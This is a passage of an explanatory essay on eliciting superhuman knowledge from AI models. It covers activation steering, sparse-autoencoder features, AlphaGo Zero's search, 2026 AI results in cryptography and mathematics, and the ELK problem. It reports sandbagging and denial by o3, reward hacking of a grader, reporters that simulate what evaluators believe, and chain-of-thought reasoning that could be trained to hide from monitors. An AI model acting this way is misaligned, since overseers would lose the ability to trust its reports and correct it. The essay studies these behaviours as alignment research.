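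For superhuman judgments, raising a model's odds of a right answer may matter more than the dispute suggests. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful if a supervisor can check its answers and pick out the right one. If she can't, the model is useful only if training makes a right answer likely on the first attempt.

### Base models that lack only the timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its parameters. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that made the model write that kind of sentence.

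They then had the base model write the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step was due and pushed the base model's activations in the matching direction. They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed.

With four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the combination closed on average about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, where the reasoning model scored 97.2%, and from 61.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500, where the reasoning model scored 95.8%. The researchers pushed only 5–12% of the tokens, and pushing them in random directions made the base model worse than it was alone.

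The combination closed only about 11% of the gap for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. They concede that their directions may have failed to capture what the distilled models learned.

They also argue that so few directions couldn't pass the answers to the base model. The directions alone certainly couldn't, but a 500-token solution might include 50 pushes, each in one of as many as 15 directions, and in principle that sequence could carry far more information than a short numerical answer. It is hard to see how a base model could decode the sequence, so their explanation remains more plausible. Still, the timing of the pushes came from a model that was reading the same problem and could solve it, so a human supervisor couldn't easily supply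 it.

### Starting the reasoning from inside

The smallest signal so far is a single change to a model's activations at a single moment. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into a few directions, called features, from a long list. They ran 1,000 school word problems through each model, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. From the features that differed most between the two conditions, they kept those that raised accuracy when boosted.

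They then asked new questions with the direct instruction and boosted the chosen features only as the model produced its first token. Boosting a single feature raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% when they asked for reasoning. One feature also raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 46.7% to 88.8%. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models needed five or ten features.

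The models did the extra work in writing, although the title of an earlier version of the paper, "Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought", could suggest that they did it silently. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 83 tokens on average after the push, compared with 17 without it and 234 when asked to reason. Without the push, its most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols. With it, the most likely was "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. The feature started a short chain of thought, which presumably produced the answers.

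Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such features represent reasoning. They found features that were much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features also became active when the researchers inserted a few typical words into text that contained no reasoning. For 248 of the remaining features, they had a language model write counterexamples, such as ordinary text in the style of a worked solution, or the same reasoning in different words. None of these features passed the test. Boosting three features in Gemma 3 12B left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

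In a related check by He and colleagues, a prompt that asked for words like "First" and "Next" but forbade any calculation activated Llama's feature even less than the direct instruction did. Ma and colleagues tested more thoroughly, but they chose features by activity alone, while He and colleagues also required that pushing a feature improve the answers. Both results can hold, because a feature can trigger reasoning without representing it. Similarly, someone who writes "Let x be the number of apples" has chosen a method before doing any of the work.

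The reasoning that weak supervision brings out seems to be spread widely through the model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the most active features of a small distilled reasoning model. This disrupted the model's formulas and the format of its final answers, and it wrote longer but less informative text. The researchers conclude that reasoning depends on many features acting together rather than on a separate module.

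Before a model answers, its activations also seem to reflect whether a question calls for reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had GPT-4o rate exam questions from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning) and split them at 0.5. They then subtracted a model's average activations at the end of the memory questions from its average at the end of the reasoning questions. The resulting direction in the model's activations also separated mathematics problems from trivia, in several languages. In Llama 3 8B, questions' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings, and coding problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle. In three of four model families, the base model and its chat version showed nearly the same pattern, so the distinction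 probably forms in pretraining.

A supervisor could use this direction to guess which questions a model should think about before she reads its activations. But GPT-4o rated the questions, not how the model answers them. A model may have memorised the answer to a problem that seems to need reasoning, and the direction might not show this.

### Which method does the signal start?

If eight problems or one push can start a method, the answers that follow are only as good as the method. On 200 word problems, the feature that starts reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B was about as active before wrong answers as before right ones. Boosting that feature left accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, at 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, since reasoning doesn't help if the model can't do the science.

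Several methods can also earn the same reward. Suppose a supervisor wants a model to recognise prime numbers and rewards correct answers for numbers below 10,000, which she can look up. A model that only tries dividing by the 25 primes below 100 gets full marks, because every composite number in that range has at least one of them as a factor. So does a model that runs the remainder test, with its refinements.

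The two methods can give different answers on 40-digit numbers. About 12% of these numbers have no prime factor below 100, but only about 1.1% are prime, so when the division method labels one prime, it is wrong about nine times in ten. Adding more numbers below 10,000 to the training set would not help, because both methods classify all of them correctly.

In this case, the supervisor could discover the problem by running a standard primality program on a few 40-digit numbers. With proofs, she could reward correct verdicts on textbook examples, but a model might earn those rewards either by checking each step or by comparing the proof with sound ones it has seen. The two methods could give different verdicts on a long new proof that nobody can follow.

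## Were the superhuman answers so far stored in a model or worked out on request?

Nearly all the experiments on recall and reasoning used questions that people could already answer. A few AI systems have produced answers that no person had found, first in board games and then, in 2026, in mathematics and cryptography. Board games are easier to study because the same neural network can play with or without search, and the difference in strength shows how much the system works out after it sees the position.

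### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a board position and, in one pass, produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate, from −1 to 1, of who will win.

The program can simply play the move that the network rates most probable. It can also search first. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a search made up of many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the average value of every move along the way. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest

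Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it tried most often.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1, and the constant of proportionality is 1. After nine visits to A with an average value of 0 (an even game), A scores 0 + 0.6/10 = 0.06. B, still untried, scores 0.1, so the next simulation tries B. If B leads to a position worth 0.5, its score rises to 0.5 + 0.1/2 = 0.55, and the search keeps returning to it. The program may then play B, which the network alone would have passed over.

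Silver and colleagues measured the difference in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | 3,144 |
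| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. By these ratings, the network alone would win only about one game in 50 against the program that beat Lee Sedol, but with search it would almost never lose to that program. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play therefore came mostly from search during the game.

But the network alone, with a single pass, was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, so it would win more than a third of their games. AlphaGo Fan, from two years earlier, had a weaker network but also used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

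### How training moves an answer into the network

AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For every position, it records the share of visits that each move received and who eventually won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
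4. The program plays new games with the improved network.

The quantity that training makes smaller is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of visits each move received, and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large.

If the search in the example gave B 80% of its visits and A the other 20%, the middle term is 1.94 with the network's original probabilities and falls to 0.50 if those probabilities match the visit shares. The next time a similar position comes up, the network proposes B immediately, so the search can use its simulations on what happens after B and may find something better. The result of that search becomes the next training target.

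Researchers call this method expert iteration because the search acts as an expert whose moves the network learns to imitate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies the same method to other games. In Go, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours.

In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones across the board, and each move forces the next. Human beginners learn ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. The network may have learned them late because following a ladder takes a long chain of dependent steps, which is hard to fit into a fixed number of layers.

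### Looking ahead within a single pass

Chess networks have become much better at playing without search. The transformer in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, learned to reproduce a strong chess engine's evaluations, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes it as playing at grandmaster level without search. Grandmaster level is still a human level, far below the strongest engines, so this result doesn't by itself show superhuman play from a single pass through the network.

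There are far too many chess positions for the network to have memorised its moves. It could instead rely on rules of thumb about what good positions look like, or calculate what happens after each move while it processes the board.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence of calculation in Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. They studied the network that proposes moves, without the engine's search. In some positions, the network's output depended unusually strongly on its activations at the squares of moves it would make later. A simple probe on the activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network had thus worked out a later move in the same pass that chose the current one, much as a language model can work out an atomic number, 86, before naming the element,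 radon.

The 92% figure applies to positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, and the researchers chose positions that are difficult to judge without looking ahead. Performance could be quite different on ordinary positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

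According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits learned in training can override the network's look-ahead. A probe in a middle layer might therefore find a better move than the one the network plays. As with the models that Mallen and colleagues trained to give false answers, the final output isn't always the best place to look for a model's best answer.

### How much search can training replace?

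*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measures the trade-off between computing power spent on training and during play. The study trained many AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in computing power for training, a model needed roughly ten times less during play to perform equally well.

If a player needs 1,000 simulations per move, training it ten times as much would cut this to about 100, and training it 1,000 times as much would cut it to a single pass through the network. If the same rate held in Go, AlphaGo Zero's bare network would need 1,600 times as much training to match a search of 1,600 simulations. Its 40 days of training would become about 175 years on the same hardware. The rate may not hold over such a large range or in a different game, but the calculation shows why AlphaGo Zero still used search.

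The trade-off between training and search also suggests how to divide compute between them. Let T be the compute used for training, s the compute used to search for one answer, and m the number of answers wanted. The total is T + m × s. If T × s stays constant, the total is lowest when T = m × s, that is, when training uses as much compute as all the searches together. Heavy training therefore makes sense for a chess engine that will play billions of moves. Search is usually better for a question that someone will ask only once, unless the training also helps with many other questions.

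Some answers can get into the network only if they are found first and then memorised. Training on search results works in Go because similar positions have similar good moves. Training a network on the prime factors of RSA-896 wouldn't help it factor another number of that size, because the two answers are unrelated. More training also doesn't add layers, so a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, like the squarings in a primality test, still won't fit into one pass through the network. In Hex, the training compute needed to reach a given level of play grew exponentially with the size of the board, so a network that plays well on a small board may need far more training to do so on a larger one.

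Expert iteration also needs an outside standard. In Go, the rules determine who won, and that result corrects the network when its search is wrong. Without such a result, a network trained on its own search could become more confident in its mistakes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's network also holds ideas that people can learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, along with positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and all four got better at solving them. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't have but can grasp.

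This is probably the best example so far of researchers reading superhuman content out of a network and checking it with people. Nobody had taught AlphaZero these concepts, so it could not have copied them from human games. The grandmasters could also test the concepts themselves, because a chess player can try out a suggested move and see what follows.

Four grandmasters are too few to show how reliably such teaching works, and practice with similar positions could account for some of their improvement. The concepts they learned are also ways of seeing positions, which are more like stored methods than stored answers. A player who has learned a concept still has to calculate whether it applies, and AlphaZero's own search would often find moves that the concept alone doesn't suggest.

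### Cryptography and mathematics in 2026

Language models have now found new results in mathematics and cryptography, and developers have published some figures on how much work the models did:

| Result | Reported effort | Published record of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | About 60 hours and $100,000 | A description of the process |
| Attack on 7-round AES, July | One billion output tokens and $100,000 | The chain of thought that led to the central idea |
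| Ten mathematical results, August | Tokens worth roughly $2,000 | The model's narration of its thinking for each result |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens | A description of the process |
| Results on 372 problems, October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average | Summaries for ten results |

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that can resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack if it could be found efficiently, but they didn't know whether this was possible for HAWK. Several copies of the model read the published research, reasoned about the mathematics and ran experiments. One copy rejected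 the central idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

The two copies had the same parameters but at first disagreed about the idea. If the parameters had stored a clear answer about it, both copies should have recognised it. The model had stored much of the background, or could look it up, but it had to work out that the attack was possible.

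The attack on AES, a widely used encryption standard, is an even clearer case of an answer worked out on request. Researchers often study weakened versions of AES, and Anthropic's team wanted a better attack on a version with seven rounds instead of the full ten. At first the model wouldn't try, writing that even five or six rounds were "just genuinely hard". The researcher encouraged it and reminded it to look for something new, but gave it no cryptographic ideas. After several days and several hundred million tokens, the model found the central idea, and further work produced an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

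The model would probably have said no if a supervisor had asked it directly whether a better attack was possible. The researcher's short messages got it to start a long search, and kept it on the problem when it would have chosen an easier one. They didn't pick out a stored answer, because the stored answer was wrong.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 4,000 problems were attempted, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), with an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate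 that this took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

At one pass per token, a typical result took millions of passes, while a probe reads only the one at the end of a question. The average covers only the successes. If the model spent as long on each failure, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for every result it published. The average also hides large differences. Leech and colleagues note that a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

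Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, took much more work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents first solved a similar problem without viscosity, and OpenAI gave them that solution as a starting point for the full problem. OpenAI also used another system to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. As in expert iteration, the result of one long search became the starting point for the next, but here it went into the prompt, so the model's parameters could stay the same.

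It is less clear how much effort the August results took. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed for "these problems" at about $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, reads this as the cost of each result, and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it spent that much on without solving them.

### A verdict is easier to store than a proof

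Long reasoning doesn't prove that a model lacked the answer at the start. DeepSeek-R1 often kept writing for a long time after its answer had settled. A model might also guess correctly that a conjecture is true and then spend three hours proving it.

The theorem L = BPL, one of the October results, concerns whether random choices help computers that have very little memory. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that its truth was never in serious doubt. The proof was new, but a model that had learned expert opinion could have answered immediately that the theorem was true, and a few labels might have been enough to elicit that answer.

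Another October result showed that a quantum computer with the right source of yes/no answers can carry out any quantum operation efficiently. This settled a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and most experts had expected the opposite answer. A model that repeated expert opinion would have been wrong, and so would a probe that read that opinion from the model's activations. Probes and small label sets are therefore least reliable when experts are mistaken, which is when a superhuman answer would be most valuable.

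The proofs also contain ideas that don't seem to come from the existing literature. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In messages Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz says the model's proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" that no one had used for the purpose. When Aaronson wrote, almost no one had understood any of the October proofs. A computer can check the ones the model also wrote in the formal language Lean, 42% of them by Leech and colleagues' count.

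### Was any of it known in advance?

A model can appear to discover something it has read. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of those problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print.

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 tried to rule out memorised answers by using ten research questions whose answers had never been published. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its model's ten attempts were probably correct. It had also believed another was correct but later withdrew that judgment. The Stack reports that researchers prompted the model along the way and did not keep clear transcripts, so it is hard to tell how much of the reasoning came from the model.

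A model may also have learned from unpublished work. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been making progress on a related problem when OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes project, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Its agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, so the record doesn't show which published ideas the model remembered and which it looked up.

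OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results. For the rest, outsiders can't see when the decisive idea appeared or whether a prompt hinted at it. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI also disclosed nothing about the training data. It is therefore unclear how close the training text came to each solution. The text is very unlikely to have contained complete, unnoticed proofs of hundreds of well-known open problems, but it may have contained some of the steps.

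OpenAI could test part of this by giving the model the statements it went on to prove or disprove, mixed with their negations, and asking for a verdict on each with no reasoning allowed. If the model did no better than expert opinion at the time, its correct verdicts against that opinion came from the reasoning. If it did much better, some of the judgment was already available in a single pass, and a probe might have found it. The test needs a model whose training ended before October 2026, because later models can learn these verdicts from the published proofs.

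## Can a model be trained to report truthfully on conclusions it reaches by reasoning?

A supervisor who can't check a model's verdict on a long proof might settle for an honest account of what the model concluded. But someone has to train the model to give that account, and a trainer can only grade answers she can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out this problem before reasoning models existed, using the example of a diamond in a vault. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

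### The vault and its camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for its owners to run by hand, and they watch the diamond through a camera. The system's core is a predictor, a model trained to take the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predict what the camera would show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

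People can't follow the more complicated sequences, one of which might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could choose that sequence. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have worked out, in some form, that the video would no longer match the room. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the model to report such facts, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

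The starting point is to attach a reporter, an extra output part that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers "no", the owners can reject the plan without needing an explanation of how a theft would work.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people understand. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is crude, and people label what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also be honest about thefts that nobody could spot.

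To see what else it might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which directly affect which others. Inference means working out the probable values of the unseen variables from the seen ones. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in the room, while a person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is.

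One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables. It searches the points in the room for the diamond and reports its location. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
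|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with expert camera tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so adding more examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

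Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, deliberately tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. There might be 100 weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. If the operator exploits number 9 and an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, matches every label, but it would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

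The same difficulty affects plans to extrapolate from better and better evaluators, which several entrants proposed in a contest the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022. One could train a reporter on verdicts from people given an hour, a day and a month to check a proof, and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the reporter might instead learn to imitate a particular evaluator further along the series, such as one given a year, who can still be fooled.

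### Reusing inference the predictor has done

If the training data don't distinguish the two reporters, a developer could penalise complexity. This might favour the translator, which needs only definitions, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human thinking. But the human model has a fixed size, and the definitions may become more complicated as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the translator could be the more complex of the two.

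A penalty on computation time has a better argument behind it. Training would minimise

question-answering loss + λ × time taken to answer

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The human simulator has to do inference in the human network for every question. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, much as a probe can read an answer that a model has already worked out.

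Some invented numbers illustrate when this works. Suppose the predictor's network has 10^13 variables and the translator has to look at one in a thousand of them, which takes 10^10 steps. If the human simulator can do its inference in 10^9 steps, the penalty favours it, because it takes a tenth as many steps as the translator. But if the training questions need 10^12 steps of inference from the video, the penalty favours the translator, which takes a hundredth as many steps because the predictor has already done the hard part.

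Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that the training questions may not be hard enough. Some inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, certainly take too much computation for the human simulator, but the predictor couldn't solve them either, so both reporters would fail. The penalty needs questions that are hard to answer from the video but that the predictor has answered, and the labeller must know the answers for certain. Christiano and colleagues left open whether anyone could build such a dataset. They found this counterexample much less discouraging than those to their earlier proposals.

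Arithmetic could supply some questions whose answers the supervisor knows but a reasoning model has to work out. She can multiply two primes she has picked and show the model only the product. Once the model has found the factors, a reporter can copy them, while a reporter that ignored the model's work would have to factor the number again. Proofs are less convenient because, although she can plant a mistake in a proof and know that it is faulty, a new proof she writes may not be sound.

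### When nobody has done the inference

The predictor needs to calculate only what helps it predict the video. It must account for tampering, because tampering changes what the camera will show. But suppose the thief leaves a card on the pedestal with a 40-digit number on it, and the owner asks whether the number is prime. The predictor needs the digits to predict the picture, but it doesn't need to work out whether the number is prime.

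The translator then has nothing to translate. It could run the remainder test itself, but any other reporter could do so with the same amount of computation, so the translator loses the speed advantage that the time penalty relied on. The penalty might even favour a reporter that skips the test and always answers "composite", which is nearly always right.

Strictly speaking, this isn't a failure to solve ELK. Christiano and colleagues ask only that the model not give an answer it clearly knows to be worse than another. They don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it: some feature of the model's calculation should track the fact, and the model should do better at its task because of that. By these signs, the model doesn't know whether the number on the card is prime. They also require the model with a reporter to run in about the same time as the original, which leaves little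 room for a long new calculation.

A perfect solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would reveal conclusions that a model has already reached and used, but a supervisor would still have to make the model check a new proof before it could report whether the proof is valid.

Having the reporter wait for a conclusion conflicts with another of their ideas, which is to penalise reporters that depend on late results. The translator should be able to read variables about the diamond itself, while the human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. The penalty counts the work the predictor had to do before the reporter could answer, as well as the reporter's own work. Suppose a thief takes the diamond after 10 minutes behind a fake screen, and the screen rips after 40. The translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has worked out the first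 10 minutes. The human simulator can't report this until the predictor reaches the rip, because a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe until then.

In the counterexample, a more careful thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. People will then certainly believe the diamond is safe, though the thief may still take it. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps on the training cases, training can produce a reporter that uses it.

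This kind of shortcut seems especially likely with long proofs. A model may be able to tell from the style and the first few pages that a referee would accept a proof, long before it reaches a gap on page 30. A penalty on late results would then reward a reporter for predicting the referee's verdict.

Christiano and colleagues also considered checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many different inputs. A human simulator treats each video separately, so it might report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one. But a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, and they suspect that this would sometimes take less computation than translating.

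### Learned reasoning and learned optimisation

Most of their analysis concerns predictors that do inference in a fixed network. An appendix, which they describe as preliminary, covers predictors that reason, learn or plan while working on a question.

They expect plain reasoning to need no special technique. For example, a predictor might store statements in a logical language and derive new ones. Each deduction changes what the predictor represents, just as a step of inference in a Bayes net does. A translator that understands the predictor's language could read the derived statements just as it reads the original ones. They think this should hold even if the predictor uses rules of thumb to choose its next deduction.

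A difficulty arises when the predictor trains a model of its own. For instance, after seeing what kinds of object are in the vault, it might train a small network to simulate how they collide. That network could hold knowledge in a form the outer reporter was not trained to translate, and the form could change with every input. The reporter would have to learn a new translation each time, which is a small version of the original problem. It might instead learn to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would, which would be another human simulator.

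They also consider a predictor that plans. It might have something like pen and paper, and use an inner model of the world to decide what to write there to reach a good prediction. Knowledge could then exist both in the inner model and in whatever the predictor calculates on the paper. An advanced planner might even design a new kind of AI and run it there.

Their suggestions for these cases are tentative:

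- Inform the human labellers. A separate process finds the inner model and presents it to people in a form they can use. They apply a solution to ELK to the inner model, label cases they couldn't otherwise have judged, and train the outer reporter on these labels.
- Ask for a certificate. If a reporter is the fastest one that answers a wide range of questions well, that is some evidence that its other answers are honest. The model could be required to supply similar evidence for its inner reporter along with each answer.
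- Do nothing, and hope that a good solution to the outer problem carries over to the inner one. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work for their own penalties. Searching for an inner reporter takes far more computation than using it once, so a penalty on the total would mostly discourage the search.

They didn't claim to have solved any of this. If a powerful AI arrived too soon, their fallback was to train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. They thought this might work in simple cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

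### What readable reasoning makes easier

Reasoning models allow a partial test of the claim that reasoning needs no special technique, because they write many of their deductions in ordinary language. Those steps need much less translation. For example, if a model writes that the remainder is not 1 and the number is therefore composite, a supervisor can read this herself.

Writing out the reasoning also restores the advantage of reusing inference the model has already done. After a model has used a million tokens to work out a proof, its verdict is in the text and probably in its activations, and a reporter can read it using only a few tokens. A reporter that instead simulated a careful referee would have to check the proof again. Simulating a hasty referee would take less computation, but a supervisor who compared the report with the written argument would have some chance of noticing.

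Balesni and colleagues point out that reasoning that must pass through text may also give people a way to oversee capable agents. How much of the reasoning passes through text depends on the question. Boppana and colleagues found that models often have their answer to an easy question long before they stop writing.

The appendix assumed a translator that knows what the statements in the predictor's language mean. But the words in a chain of thought may not mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, inserted invented pieces of reasoning into models' chains of thought. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models didn't report this when asked, so their reports about their own reasoning were unreliable.

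ARC's contest produced a more basic reason for caution. One family of proposals had the predictor hand part of its work to a second AI that reasons in human terms. An honest description of the situation should get the most useful help from this second AI, so training would reward honest translation. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor needs the result of some calculation, so it describes an imaginary room where a computer is running that calculation. The second AI works out the computer's output because it seems to matter to the story. The predictor gets its result from a description that has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

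A chain of thought is in a similar position. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards any text that helps the model get the answer right, whether or not that text is a true account of the model's reasons. The imaginary computer is an extreme case, because models learn to write from human text and their chains of thought start out close to ordinary reasoning. But the reward for final answers does nothing to keep them close to it.

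The harder cases in the appendix are no longer just hypothetical either. A reasoning model that decides what to try next, and when to give up, is planning on a scratchpad. Agents also train models as part of their work, as the nine AI agents did when they searched for better weak-to-strong training methods. The scratchpad makes such an inner model easy to find, since the agent writes the training program where people can read it. The labellers would then know which network to question, but they would still need a way to get honest answers from it.

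### When the model can reason about its evaluator

In the vault example, the human simulator has to spend resources on modeling people. A language model has already learned a great deal about how people judge arguments, because it was trained on their writing. A reasoning model can also explicitly consider what an evaluator will notice. It could report honestly on the proofs she can check and tell her what she wants to hear about the rest.

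When Christiano and colleagues discussed doing nothing about planners, they expected a sufficiently powerful model to know whether an input could plausibly appear in its training data, and to behave quite differently on inputs that couldn't. The model may easily recognise questions that call for superhuman judgment as such inputs, because a trainer can't reliably grade answers that nobody can check. The questions for which she most needs an honest reporter are therefore also the ones least like its training.

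Some models have already concealed what they did. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and denied it when asked. This shows that a model can use a fact in choosing its answer and then misreport it, which is the behaviour a reporter is supposed to prevent, though it doesn't show that models generally behave as human simulators.

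Readable reasoning could expose such behaviour if the model writes about its evaluator. But if a developer penalises those passages, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on the same considerations. The post *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* (2026) calls the readability of chains of thought fragile, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally trained against them.

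### Later attempts to build a reporter

*Split Personality Training* comes close to building the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described. It trains an honest persona into a model to reveal what the main persona conceals. The paper tests this on a model that Anthropic built for practising audits, which exploits flaws in the system that grades it. The honest persona detected the cheating and named the specific bias the model was exploiting.

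These biases were fictional, so an outside reviewer couldn't have guessed them. The test is unusually good at separating translators from human simulators, because a reporter limited to what a person could see would have failed it. But the biases were already stored in the model's parameters from earlier training, so the result doesn't show that the persona would report honestly on a conclusion the model had just reached by a long argument.

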